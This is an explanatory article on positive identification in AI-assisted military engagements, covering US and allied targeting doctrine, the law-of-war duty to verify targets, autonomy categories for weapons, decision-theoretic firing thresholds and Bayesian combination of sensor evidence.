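# Positive identification in AI-assisted military engagements, and when point defence may act without human confirmation

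## What positive identification means and where it falls in an engagement

Positive identification (PID) is the requirement that a military force establish what a target is, to a stated level of confidence, before firing at it. It is meant to prevent fire on friendly forces, neutral parties and civilians. It applies to both an infantryman at a checkpoint and a missile crew at a radar display, though they work from very different evidence. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can sort sensor data and propose identities faster than people can, but a person usually decides whether to fire. The usual candidate for an exception is automated point defence, meaning guns and missiles that protect one ship, vehicle or base from incoming weapons. Those weapons may arrive too fast, or too many at once, for anyone to approve each shot.

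### One radar contact, from detection to assessment

When an air-defence battery guards an air base in wartime, the first step is detection, in which its radar picks up a new return. The system then opens a track, a running record of the object's position, motion and assigned identity, and extends it with each new return from the object. The crew or their software uses the object's speed, height and strength of return to classify it as a jet, a helicopter, a cruise missile, a small drone or a flock of birds.

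Identification then establishes whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral. The crew send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which is a coded radio question. A correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile. The crew also compare any radio or radar emissions with those of known aircraft, and ask other units where the object came from. If these checks are inconclusive, the track stays "unknown". Someone authorised to do so then decides whether to engage. If the weapon fires, the crew assess whether the object came down or needs a second shot.

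PID comes between classification and the decision to fire. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, divides the engagement of a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. During "find", sensors detect a possible target. During "fix", staff focus the sensors on it to confirm its identity and precise location, and PID is one of the outputs of that step. The legal check comes later, in the "target" step, after the target has been identified. Staff then review the law of war and the rules of engagement (ROE), which are a force's orders on when, where and against what it may use force. They also estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval.

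The word "track" means different things in the two sequences. An air-defence system starts a track at first detection, before anyone knows what the object is, whereas the targeting manual uses the word for continuing to watch a target that staff have already identified. Continuity matters in both because an identity attaches to a track, and after a gap nobody can be sure that the object now on the screen is the one the crew identified. The Joint Chiefs warn that if the sensors lose the target, staff will probably have to repeat the "fix" step and perhaps the "find" step.

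The steps can also overlap. When a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, "find" and "fix" can finish almost together, and coordination and approval take much less time. Identity checks continue after the order to engage, in case something changes that should stop the shot.

### Two definitions of PID

Ground troops and air defenders use the term "positive identification" (PID) slightly differently. The rules-of-engagement card that US-led land forces carried into Iraq in 2003 defined PID as a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target. Soldiers without PID had to refer the decision to their next higher commander. The definition specifies what a soldier must conclude and with how much confidence, but not what evidence to use.

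The joint manuals define PID by the evidence for it. The targeting manual calls it "an identification derived from observation and analysis of target characteristics". The air-defence manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (JP 3-01, 2017), lists the permissible sources: point of origin, visual recognition, equipment that detects electronic emissions, IFF, "non-cooperative target recognition" (recognising an aircraft by its physical signature, without any reply from it) and other physics-based techniques. Under this wording, a positive identification doesn't have to be "hostile". An aircraft that returns the right IFF code has been positively identified as a friend. Some of the listed methods can only identify friends, so an object that fails them remains unknown.

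For a decision to fire, PID combines both usages. It means using evidence about the object itself to establish, with the confidence the rules require, that the object is a lawful target.

A related term, combat identification, covers the whole process of characterising an object well enough "to support an engagement decision". The Joint Chiefs define the objective of combat identification as the highest-confidence PID possible. When PID is unavailable, the aim becomes whatever level of confidence the rules of engagement will support, and the commander weighs confidence in the identification method against the risk of a wrong identification. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a simultaneous attack by many aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction. A commander in that position may accept weaker identification, and a greater danger of hitting friendly aircraft,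 to reduce the chance that one attacker gets through. PID was therefore never an absolute condition for firing in US air defence, even before AI became an issue.

The Joint Staff has since reissued JP 3-01, in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists only one change to the definition of combat identification, the replacement of "attaining" with "achieving". The targeting manual may have changed more. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western press reports, says the Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine to allow for a future in which AI initiates actions under human control. It also says the revised text specifies that humans initiate them under present rules. This evidence is second-hand, but it is enough reason to treat the 2018 wording as possibly superseded.

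### Identification from behaviour

If the battery's contact answers no IFF query and matches no known emission, the crew can still check whether it is flying where friendly aircraft have agreed to fly. This is procedural identification, which means inferring what an aircraft or vehicle is from whether it follows agreed routes, times, heights or zones. Under the Joint Chiefs' air-defence manual, crews assume an aircraft is friendly as long as it follows the rules, and may assume it is hostile if it breaks them and nobody has positively identified it by other means.

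Inferring identity from an aircraft's conduct is quick and easy, and it works when radios and IFF sets fail. But the same conduct can have several explanations. A damaged friendly bomber returning off its route breaks the rules, as does an airliner with a navigation fault, and an enemy pilot who has learned the corridor can follow them. The Joint Chiefs describe relying on procedural identification without PID as a low-confidence, high-risk choice, and leave it to the commander. They give a similar warning about "formation assessment", which they also call "guilt by association", in which a crew applies one aircraft's identity to others flying with it.

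Software can also do this sorting. Aegis warships, aircraft carriers and Patriot missile batteries have a function that identifies tracks automatically, with "no man in the loop", in the manual's phrase. This reduces the crew's workload when there are many tracks. The Joint Chiefs also list the risks: mistaken identity, fire on friendly forces or civilians, and accidental protection for the enemy.

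### Identity, lawfulness and authority

An engagement raises three questions, each of which needs its own answer: what the object is, whether the force may lawfully attack it, and whether the person at the console may order the attack.

A correctly identified target may still be unlawful to attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Law of War (LoW) Advanced* (2018), a training course for personnel about to deploy, gives the example of an abandoned, inoperable tank. It is plainly a military vehicle, but it may fail the legal test, because a target must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage. The course also treats tanker trucks that carried oil for the Islamic State group as lawful targets, because the revenue bought weapons and paid fighters. Identifying them as trucks would not have been enough to establish that. In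 the air, civilian aircraft, including those an adversary operates, may use an international corridor until the proper authority closes it, so identifying an airliner as the enemy's does not make it a target.

PID is also partly a matter of policy. Marchant (2019) discusses it together with ROE under the heading "Rules other than Law" in *Know Your Enemy*, a doctoral thesis comparing American, British and German practice. The law of armed conflict separately requires forces to verify targets, with its own standard of certainty, and a force's PID rule may be stricter than that requirement.

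The Joint Chiefs distinguish three kinds of authority that command can grant in air defence. Identification authority allows a unit to assign an identity to a track. Commit authority allows it to prepare to engage, for instance by moving a fighter into position or directing a battery to follow the object, but not to fire. Firing requires engagement authority, which a senior commander may delegate to lower levels or withhold to avoid an accidental escalation. The ROE may still forbid a unit with engagement authority to fire, for example because the target is beyond visual range or across an international border.

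Commanders also set a weapons control status, which determines when crews may fire at contacts they cannot identify. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. On the same evidence, the battery may therefore fire at its unknown contact under "free" but not under "tight".

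### Hostile act and hostile intent

Forces may also lawfully fire in self-defence, which does not depend on knowing whose the object is. The standing US rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against people and property they have orders to protect, and hostile intent as the threat of an imminent attack of that kind. The Joint Chiefs say that unit commanders always retain the right and obligation to defend against either. Forces should try to de-escalate if time and circumstances permit, and the nature, duration and scope of their response should not exceed what is needed to respond decisively.

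If the unknown aircraft releases a bomb at the air base, the crew may shoot it down without learning its nationality, because the attack shows that it is hostile, which IFF could not establish. By contrast, when a competent authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members whatever they are doing. PID is so important in that case because the decision to attack depends on who they are.

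Hostile intent is much harder to judge than a hostile act, because the crew must infer it before anything has happened. An aircraft that descends towards the base, stays silent on the radio and points its radar at the battery would look as if it were starting an attack, but descent and silence alone would also fit a civilian pilot in trouble. Departure from an assigned route, which is the usual trigger for a hostile label under procedural identification, is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the aircraft broke a traffic rule, not that it is about to attack. Self-defence thus relaxes the demand to know who the other party is, but the crew still need evidence that this particular object is the source of the threat.

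### Who selects the target

The place of a human being in the sequence gives rise to another vocabulary. The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update within 90 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. Its existing categories turn on who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
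- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
- A fully autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets with no further action by an operator.

Academic writers instead use the terms human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the pending revision, roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with operator supervision. If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop holds its fire, while one with a human on the loop shoots.

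Officials do not always keep to this usage. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That statement fits operator-supervised weapons only if "in the loop" includes "on the loop".

A weapon's category depends on both what it can do and how a force uses it. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drone, which the company has marketed as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each engagement, so in practice the drone works as a semi-autonomous weapon.

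A "semi-autonomous" weapon may still fire without human confirmation, if confirmation means that a person approves each particular engagement beforehand. An operator may select a group, such as a formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. Just Security's article describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the original selection still covers a lone tank that the swarm finds nearby.

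An officer who approves a shot at a track that software has labelled hostile has confirmed the engagement, but may have added no evidence of what the object is. The three categories describe control over the weapon, so a weapon can fall into the most restrictive one even when a machine does all the identifying. CSIS argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, because advances in AI have made it part of what delivers force, alongside the drone or munition.

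### Point defence and area defence

Point defence is the short-range defence of one ship, vehicle, base or other site against weapons heading for it, while area defence covers a broad region, often with both fighters and long-range missiles. The U.S. Air Force course lists two American systems with autonomous functions for point defence. Both are meant for attacks that leave little time to respond, or for saturation attacks, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one. The Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM) detects launches against a base and intercepts the rounds in flight. It is in effect a land version of Phalanx, the radar-controlled rapid-fire gun that warships carry as a last line of defence. The other, Aegis, is the combat system of American destroyers. It links detection, command and weapons and can deal with several threats at once.

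Whether a system is providing area or point defence depends on its task, and the same system can do either. An Aegis ship can protect a whole fleet with long-range missiles or defend only itself, and a Patriot battery may cover a region or a single airfield. The task changes the problem of identification. A crew defending an area have to judge objects at long range, many of which, including airliners, are only passing through. A C-RAM crew face objects heading for their own base, and a mortar round in flight has no friendly or civilian use that an IFF reply could reveal. A drone or low-flying aircraft, however, could be friendly or civilian even at short range. The Joint Chiefs note that small drones flown by American forces and their partners often carry no IFF and can look identical to the enemy's.

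## How certain the firer must be

When a small drone does not answer IFF queries and looks identical to the enemy's, the crew watching it may never know for certain whose it is. The law of armed conflict does not require complete certainty before they fire, but they must check the target and hold fire if too much doubt remains. Lawyers and governments disagree about how much doubt the law allows.

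### The duty to verify and the rule of doubt

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that binds 174 states. The United States has not joined it but generally accepts its targeting rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty.

Under Article 57 of the Protocol, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must do "everything feasible" to check that the targets are military objectives, not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this is a duty of conduct, not of result. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which prepared the draft, had offered negotiators a version under which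 attackers "shall ensure" that they identify their targets as military. Britain objected that this implied an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the conference settled on feasibility. A crew that hits the wrong object after making every practicable check has therefore not breached Article 57, but skipping an available check may be a breach even if the target turns out to be hostile.

Switzerland and Austria argued at the conference that only senior commanders could realistically bear such duties. Most states now interpret them more broadly. Under the British manual, even individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative are responsible if they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. On that reading, a missile crew with engagement authority also has the duty.

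Under Article 50, if it is doubtful whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Under Article 52, if it is doubtful whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, attackers must presume that it is not. An airliner seems to be such an object, but a rocket is not. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, by the military-law specialists Schmitt and Schauss (2019), argues that doubt can also rule out an attack on other objects whose status is unclear.

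Read literally, these articles would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. The ICRC's commentary comes close to this reading by requiring attackers to seek more information even if their doubt is slight. Most governments and scholars reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. During drafting, Australia proposed that the presumption should last until a person's status was "otherwise established", while Belgium and Britain wanted it to last until there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates rejected both amendments and, as Schmitt and Schauss conclude, left the required level of certainty unsettled. When Britain and France ratified the Protocol, they added that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the force. The only point of wide agreement is that nobody may attack on speculation.

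### Four elements of verification

Sari divides the duty to verify into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the individual target. A force hunting a mobile rocket launcher, for example, might gather drone footage, radio intercepts and an informant's report. Its staff would then ask how old each item is, how often its source has been wrong and whether the enemy could have staged the evidence. Next they would decide whether the facts make the launcher a military objective. Finally, they would confirm that the vehicle in the weapon's path is the one described in the evidence.

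Article 57 expressly mentions only the legal decision. Sari derives the other elements from the article's wording and drafting history. To verify something is to test it against evidence, and the rules on doubt make sense only if attackers judge how far they can trust that evidence. The last element follows from the phrase "the objectives to be attacked", which refers to particular people and things. Rocket launchers as a class are military objectives, but a crew must still determine whether the object on their sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

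International judges have taken the same approach. In the *Strugar* case, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the trial chamber looked for credible intelligence about the specific targets and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeals chamber held that the general character of a zone does not determine whether attacks within it were lawful. The same reasoning counts against judging an aircraft by its formation, because the crew may have no evidence about the particular aircraft they hit.

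The duty to identify the target lasts until the attack begins. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, a place on an approved target list is not enough, and Norwegian forces must identify a person again if they lose sight of them. An attacker cannot be more confident in an identification than in its weakest element. Software may give a 99% probability that a photograph shows a launcher, but if the photograph is two days old and launchers move every night, the force can be much less sure that the launcher is still there.

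### The 2023 change in the American position

For eight years, beginning with the first edition of its Law of War Manual in 2015, the US Defense Department denied that customary law included the rule of doubt, the presumption of civilian status. The department argued that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to neglect their duty to keep military objectives apart from civilians. Critics called the department's position a plain error of law. In March 2022 the department's General Counsel, Caroline Krass, promised a congressional committee that she would review the passage, and the department published a revision in July 2023.

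*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, explains that commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. Starting from this presumption, commanders must judge in good faith, with an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. Whether the judgement is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected. The Manual adopts no "fixed standard of evidence or proof", and commanders may attack despite some doubt, but not on speculation. The Manual gives the example of a person about whom they know only that he is a man of military age.

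A new passage in the DoD Law of War Manual lists precautions that may be feasible. Staff can check a location against no-strike lists, review the reliability of their information, collect more of it, or confirm during the attack that the object is the intended target. They can also send a message to see how the target reacts, as when an intercepting aircraft gives directions to a pilot. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Krass stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflict.

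The revision changed less than the dispute over it might suggest. The earlier text had already ruled out attacks on hypothetical or speculative grounds. The revision changed the default, so a commander with no information about a person must now treat that person as a civilian. Michael Meier, the US Army's senior civilian adviser on the law of war, argued in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of expert posts on Articles of War, that this was already American practice. He pointed to a handbook that instructed soldiers and Marines to treat doubtful cases as civilian.

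Other military lawyers disagreed. One who had advised commanders on targeting complained in Articles of War that almost every targeting decision involves doubt, and that an adviser cannot usefully tell a commander to presume civilian status without saying how certain the commander must be to overcome the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, similarly found that the revision significantly changed the department's legal interpretation but created confusion about how to apply it. Schmitt, also in Articles of War, welcomed the change but conceded that the word "presumption" might make American forces overcautious.

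Sari's 2026 paper still cites the July 2023 edition of the Manual, but the institutions that support it have weakened. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has removed senior military lawyers and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that helped limit harm to civilians. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the department gutted its civilian-harm programme, and that the backlash may lead the department to partly restore it. That figure does not show how many deaths came from misidentification, but checks on reliability and no-strike lists need staff, whatever the Manual requires.

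### The standards in use

Armed forces and courts express the required confidence in several ways. The table lists the main American formulas, along with the foreign and international ones discussed by Sari and by Schmitt and Schauss.

| Standard | Where it comes from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable certainty | US rules card for Iraq (2003); French and Spanish manuals | Reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military one |
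| Near certainty | White House policy on counterterrorism strikes (2013) | Near certainty about the target, and that the strike will not injure or kill non-combatants |
| Honest and genuine belief | US Law of War Manual (2023) | A good-faith belief, on the available information, that the target is a military objective |
| More likely than not | Norwegian manual | A probability above 50% that the target is lawful |
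| Substantial doubt | British manual | Civilian treatment if substantial doubt remains after assessing all the information |
| Reasonable attacker | International judgments and expert manuals | No more doubt than a reasonable attacker in the same position would accept |

Some of these are legal tests and others are policy. The Iraq card, which Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq* reproduces, was a laminated sheet for every US soldier and Marine in the country. Its PID rule governed attacks on forces that commanders had declared hostile, and a separate rule authorised force in defence of oneself, one's unit and others. Schmitt and Schauss think the term PID has caused confusion, because "positive" suggests a fixed threshold while the legal duty depends on the circumstances. They also conclude that the term's wide use by American and allied forces does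 not prove that the law requires any specific level of certainty, because PID rules can be stricter than the law.

"Near certainty" was also a policy choice. It applied to counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and away from active war zones, where there was often more time to watch a target. It was stricter than the Iraq card because it demanded more confidence in the target and also covered bystanders. A force that was sure of its target could still fail the test because of a family in the next room.

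The "reasonable commander" test, also called the "reasonable attacker" test, is a way to judge a decision afterwards. In the 2003 *Galić* judgment, the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant. Judges assess this from the attacker's position, using the information the attacker had, so they do not punish honest mistakes that only hindsight reveals. The test gives a crew little guidance in advance, because a reasonable commander might want far more evidence before firing at an aircraft on a civil route than at one diving on a ship.

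### Why none of them states a percentage

Norway's standard comes closest to a number, but it only compares two possibilities. The lack of a number is partly deliberate. At the Geneva conference, the ICRC explained that it had kept the wording on precautions flexible so that each state could make it more precise for its own forces. States then chose such different standards that it would have been hard to agree on a common figure. A numerical threshold is also difficult because evidence such as an informant's report or a blurred image does not come with a reliable probability.

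Numbers are still worth using, because two officers can hear "reasonable certainty" and think of quite different odds. American intelligence analysts already attach percentage ranges to such words, and under their standards "likely" can mean as little as 55%. A commander who takes it to mean "almost sure" will misread the report. With numbers, a force can also check its own judgement. If crews are right in only 60% of the cases they rate at 90%, something is wrong with their training or their sensors. Marchant adds that nobody will be able to program a system to comply with the law until the standards for verification are clearer. Software that assigns identities automatically has to apply some cut-off, and outsiders will find it harder to challenge if it is unpublished.

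The main argument against a percentage is that no single figure suits every engagement. Sari calls the search for a fixed threshold misconceived, because the certainty required depends on both the military advantage and the risk that misidentification poses. A figure strict enough for a busy air corridor could leave a ship defenceless, and one that suited the ship would endanger airliners. Crews might also stop checking once they reach the figure, although Article 57 still requires every feasible check. A number guessed under pressure can also look more reliable than it is.

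These objections count against setting one figure for all attacks. They are weaker against a figure set for a particular weapon in a particular place, which a commander can explain, record and change. A force could require 0.99 where civil aircraft fly and a lower figure over a closed sea area, without claiming that the law requires either figure.

### Certainty that varies with the target

Schmitt and Schauss offer the most developed account of why the requirement should vary. They argue that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. In their formula, an attack is lawful at the identification stage when:

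value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The probability on the left has three parts: the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the strike will kill or damage the target, and how far that death or damage would produce the desired effect. The example given is an insurgent commander who may be inside a building. Live video of the commander entering gives more confidence than an informant's report from several days ago. A strike is less likely to kill the commander if the building is concrete than if it is wooden. The death may achieve little if the group can replace its leader quickly. The right side is the harm that would follow if the target were really a civilian or a civilian object. An attack to disrupt enemy command during a battle might therefore go ahead despite a chance of error that would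 rule out an attack on an ordinary fighter, even if that chance is significant.

They intend the formula to show which considerations bear on the decision and how these weigh against each other. They do not intend anyone to compute it, since nobody can measure the value of disrupting an enemy headquarters. They also decline to say where the threshold lies.

Adil Haque, a legal philosopher whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, accepts that the required certainty varies but insists on at least a "reasonable belief" that the target is lawful. The evidence that it is lawful must clearly outweigh the evidence that it is not, and must be strong enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above this minimum, the certainty Haque requires rises steeply as the target's value falls, because killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone who may kill one. A soldier who sees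 three armed men posing no immediate threat should be convinced that they are insurgents before firing. If the men seem about to attack a much larger group of people, reasonable belief is enough. Schmitt and Schauss reply that this imports moral philosophy into the law.

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, prefers fixed tiers of certainty borrowed from American constitutional law on searches. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack enemy military personnel and equipment. Attacking an object normally in civilian use would require probable cause, and attacking a civilian who appears to be taking part in the fighting, a preponderance of the evidence. Outside areas of active hostilities, attacks on unconventional targets would require something like clear and convincing proof. Corn's tiers are easier to teach than a balance of values, but they take less account of differences between targets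 of the same kind.

Schmitt and Schauss support their approach by analogy with proportionality, the rule that forbids attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They argue that since the law already weighs harm against advantage in that rule, it can also do so when setting how certain an attacker must be of a target. But proportionality applies once the attacker has identified a military objective, and the civilians at risk are bystanders. Schmitt and Schauss extend the weighing to whether the target itself is a civilian, which the presumption of civilian status was written to settle. Their approach also requires less evidence for the targets commanders most want to hit, and lets commanders judge how valuable those targets are.

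They are still right that the required certainty varies. The revised American Manual and the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities both accept this, and Haque does too, within limits. People still disagree about whether there is a minimum level of certainty that applies however valuable the target is.

### A threshold from decision theory

Decision theory gives a simpler version of the same balance. A crew or their software uses the evidence to estimate p, the probability that an object is a real threat. Let C_f be the harm of a false engagement, such as shooting down an airliner, and C_m the harm of letting a real threat through. Suppose for now that a shot always destroys its target and that the crew cannot wait for more information.

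If they fire, they cause harm only when the object is not a threat, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_f. If they hold fire, they suffer harm only when it is a threat, so the expected harm is p × C_m. Firing is the less harmful choice when:

p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_f + C_m) > C_f, and therefore:

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. Suppose a false engagement would be a hundred times worse than a miss, because what looks like a stray surveillance drone near an empty warehouse might be a small passenger aircraft. With C_f = 100 and C_m = 1, the threshold is 100/101, or about 0.99, so the crew should hold fire even at p = 0.98. In a hundred such cases, firing every time would cause 2 × 100 = 200 units of harm, while never firing would cause 98 × 1 = 98.

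Now suppose that letting the threat through would be twice as bad as a false engagement, as when a missile may be heading for a crowded ship. With C_f = 100 and C_m = 200, the threshold falls to 100/300, or about 0.33. At p = 0.34, firing is the better choice under the formula, although about two contacts in three are harmless. Over a hundred such contacts, firing every time would cause 66 × 100 = 6,600 units of harm, and holding fire every time would cause 34 × 200 = 6,800.

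The formula is a special case of Schmitt and Schauss's inequality. If destroying the target is certain to have the desired effect, and the weapon is equally likely to hit a real threat and a harmless object, the hit probability cancels out and the two rules are the same. If the hit probabilities differ, the threshold changes, and a defence that is less likely to hit a real threat than a harmless object needs better identification to justify firing. Suppose that in the second case the defenders' missile would hit a fast incoming weapon half the time but a slow airliner every time. Firing now prevents only half the expected harm from a real threat, so C_m counts as 100 instead of 200 and the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.5.

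### Why the calculation cannot settle the matter

In the second case, a crew following the formula would fire at something that is probably harmless. If the object is either a missile or a civilian aircraft, Norway's manual would forbid the attack because the object is probably not a lawful target, and Haque's minimum would forbid it too. The American Manual sets no percentage, but a commander who thinks the object is twice as likely to be an airliner as a missile can hardly hold an honest and genuine belief that it is a military objective.

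The kind of evidence matters as well as the probability. If 40% of the adult men in a village are fighters, an attacker who knows only that someone is an adult man from the village could put p at 0.4, which passes the 0.33 threshold. The formula would then allow an attack on every adult man there. The Manual's rule about men of military age forbids this, and so does the requirement to verify the individual target, because the attacker only has evidence about the village's men as a group.

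The formula also takes p as given, whereas Article 57 requires attackers to improve that estimate if they can. If another radar could resolve the doubt in five seconds and the crew have twenty, they should use it even when p already exceeds the threshold. A high p does not by itself make an attack lawful, because the rules on proportionality and precautions still apply. Even a crew certain that a drone is hostile must consider whether its wreckage would fall on a crowd.

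The two harms are no easier to quantify than the probability. The law has no rule for weighing the lives of a ship's crew against those of an airliner's passengers, and a frightened or ambitious commander can lower the threshold by assigning a higher value to C_m. The formula also treats all false engagements alike, although the presumption in Articles 50 and 52 protects civilians and civilian objects but not the attacker's own aircraft. When the Joint Chiefs accept greater danger to friendly aircraft during a mass attack, they make a policy choice about risk to their own forces. They cannot waive the presumption for an airliner in the same way.

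A force can still use the calculation to require more confidence than the legal minimum. Under Norway's standard, for example, the crew in the first case would need 0.99, because the formula's result is above the legal minimum. In the second case the result is below that minimum, so they would need more than 0.5. Rules of engagement could set either figure higher. Schmitt and Schauss would accept no fixed minimum of this kind, but they still hold that an attack needs more than speculation to support it.

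## How sensor evidence is combined and what AI speeds up

A crew estimates the probability of a threat from several kinds of evidence, any of which may be missing, ambiguous or false, and then compares that estimate with a threshold. Software has helped to combine such evidence for decades. Newer AI tools mainly speed up earlier steps, such as finding objects in images and searching old records.

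### What each source can show

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | That an aircraft returning the right code is friendly | Why another aircraft has not replied |
| Radar signature | Size, and sometimes type, from the way shape, engines and rotors affect the echo | Who is flying it, since many countries operate the same types |
| Radio and radar emissions | What kind of transmitter is operating, and in which direction | The identity of an object that stays silent or uses equipment both sides own |
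| Motion | Speed, height, course and manoeuvres, which rule out some kinds of object | The purpose of a turn or a descent |
| Imagery | Shape, markings, activity and people nearby | What is under camouflage or inside a building |
| Flight plans and routes | Which friendly and civil flights to expect, and where | Whether an unexpected flight is hostile, late or lost |
| Intelligence reports | Who has used a site or vehicle, and for what | Whether that is still true |

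The value of a piece of evidence depends on the mix of objects in the area. Suppose that 95% of friendly military aircraft return the correct IFF code and 1% of hostile ones successfully imitate it. Civil aircraft never return it because they do not carry the military code. A hostile aircraft is then about 20 times as likely as a friendly one to fail to return the code. But if every hundred aircraft include one hostile, 49 friendly and 50 civil, those that fail to return it will be roughly one hostile, two or three friendly and 50 civil. The chance that such an aircraft is hostile is only about 2%.

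Motion is the best evidence for identifying rockets and mortar rounds. They fly in a steep arc that no civilian aircraft follows, and a radar that measures part of the arc can calculate where the rocket or round will land. Speed and height are much weaker evidence of whether a small drone is armed, because a hobbyist's drone and an armed one can fly the same way.

### Matching each report to a track

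The system must first decide which object a sensor report concerns. Software predicts where each existing track should be at the time of the report, allows for sensor error and looks for a track that fits. If none fits, it starts a new track. Some systems make several attempts at a match and average them before accepting the result (Bodenmüller, *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*).

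Matching is hardest when the sensors measure different things. A radar gives range and direction, while a receiver that picks up another aircraft's radar usually gives only direction. At a distance of 100 kilometres, a one-degree error in that direction means the source could be about 1.7 kilometres to either side. When a fighter and an airliner are closer together than that, the system may attach the fighter's emissions to the airliner's track. It can then misidentify the airliner even if every later calculation is correct.

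### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Once a report belongs to a track, its weight depends on how much more often it would appear if the object were hostile than if it were not. This is the likelihood ratio. If 40% of hostile aircraft in an area give off a certain radar emission, and 2% of all the others do, detecting it has a likelihood ratio of 20. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

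odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose that one aircraft in a hundred is hostile, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. The crew receive three independent reports about one track. The first is the radar emission, with a ratio of 20. The second comes from a neighbouring unit that judges the aircraft hostile, with a ratio of 10. The third is a fast, low approach, with a ratio of 5. Together they multiply the odds by 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000:

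1/99 × 1,000 ≈ 10.1

The probability that the aircraft is hostile is therefore 10.1/11.1, or about 91%.

Now suppose that the neighbouring unit never observed the aircraft and only passed on the same radar emission. Its report adds nothing, so its ratio is 1 instead of 10:

1/99 × 20 × 5 ≈ 1.01

The probability falls to about 50%. The crew's screen may show three reports in both cases, but a crew with an 80% threshold should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second.

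Many reports overlap only in part. The ratio for the second report should then be how much more likely that report is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is not, given what the crew know from the first. If the overlap cuts the ratio for the neighbour's report from 10 to 3, the probability that the aircraft is hostile is about 75%. Few forces will have measured such overlaps in combat, so they often have to guess the size of the correction.

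The prior matters just as much. With the same three independent reports, prior odds of 1 to 999, as on a busy civil air route, give only a 50% probability that the aircraft is hostile. If half the aircraft in the area are hostile, the probability is 99.9%. A prior that suited the first day of a war can be badly wrong a week later, after civil flights have resumed.

### NATO's standard method

NATO's *STANAG 4162* (2009 edition, since replaced) sets out an "Identification Data Combining Process" for air, sea and land systems to share. Bodenmüller, who worked on such systems at Airbus Defence and Space, describes how the process applies Bayes' rule to more than two possible identities.

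Each type of sensor has a table showing how often it gives each possible report about each kind of object. When a report arrives, the software looks up the matching row of likelihoods and multiplies it with the rows from other sensors of the same type. A second table then translates the result into categories that all sources share, such as own, enemy or non-aligned forces, each divided into civil and military. This is necessary because a receiver may distinguish one radar model from another, but the commander wants to know whose aircraft it is. Engineers can prepare different tables for different conditions, such as when an enemy is jamming a radar.

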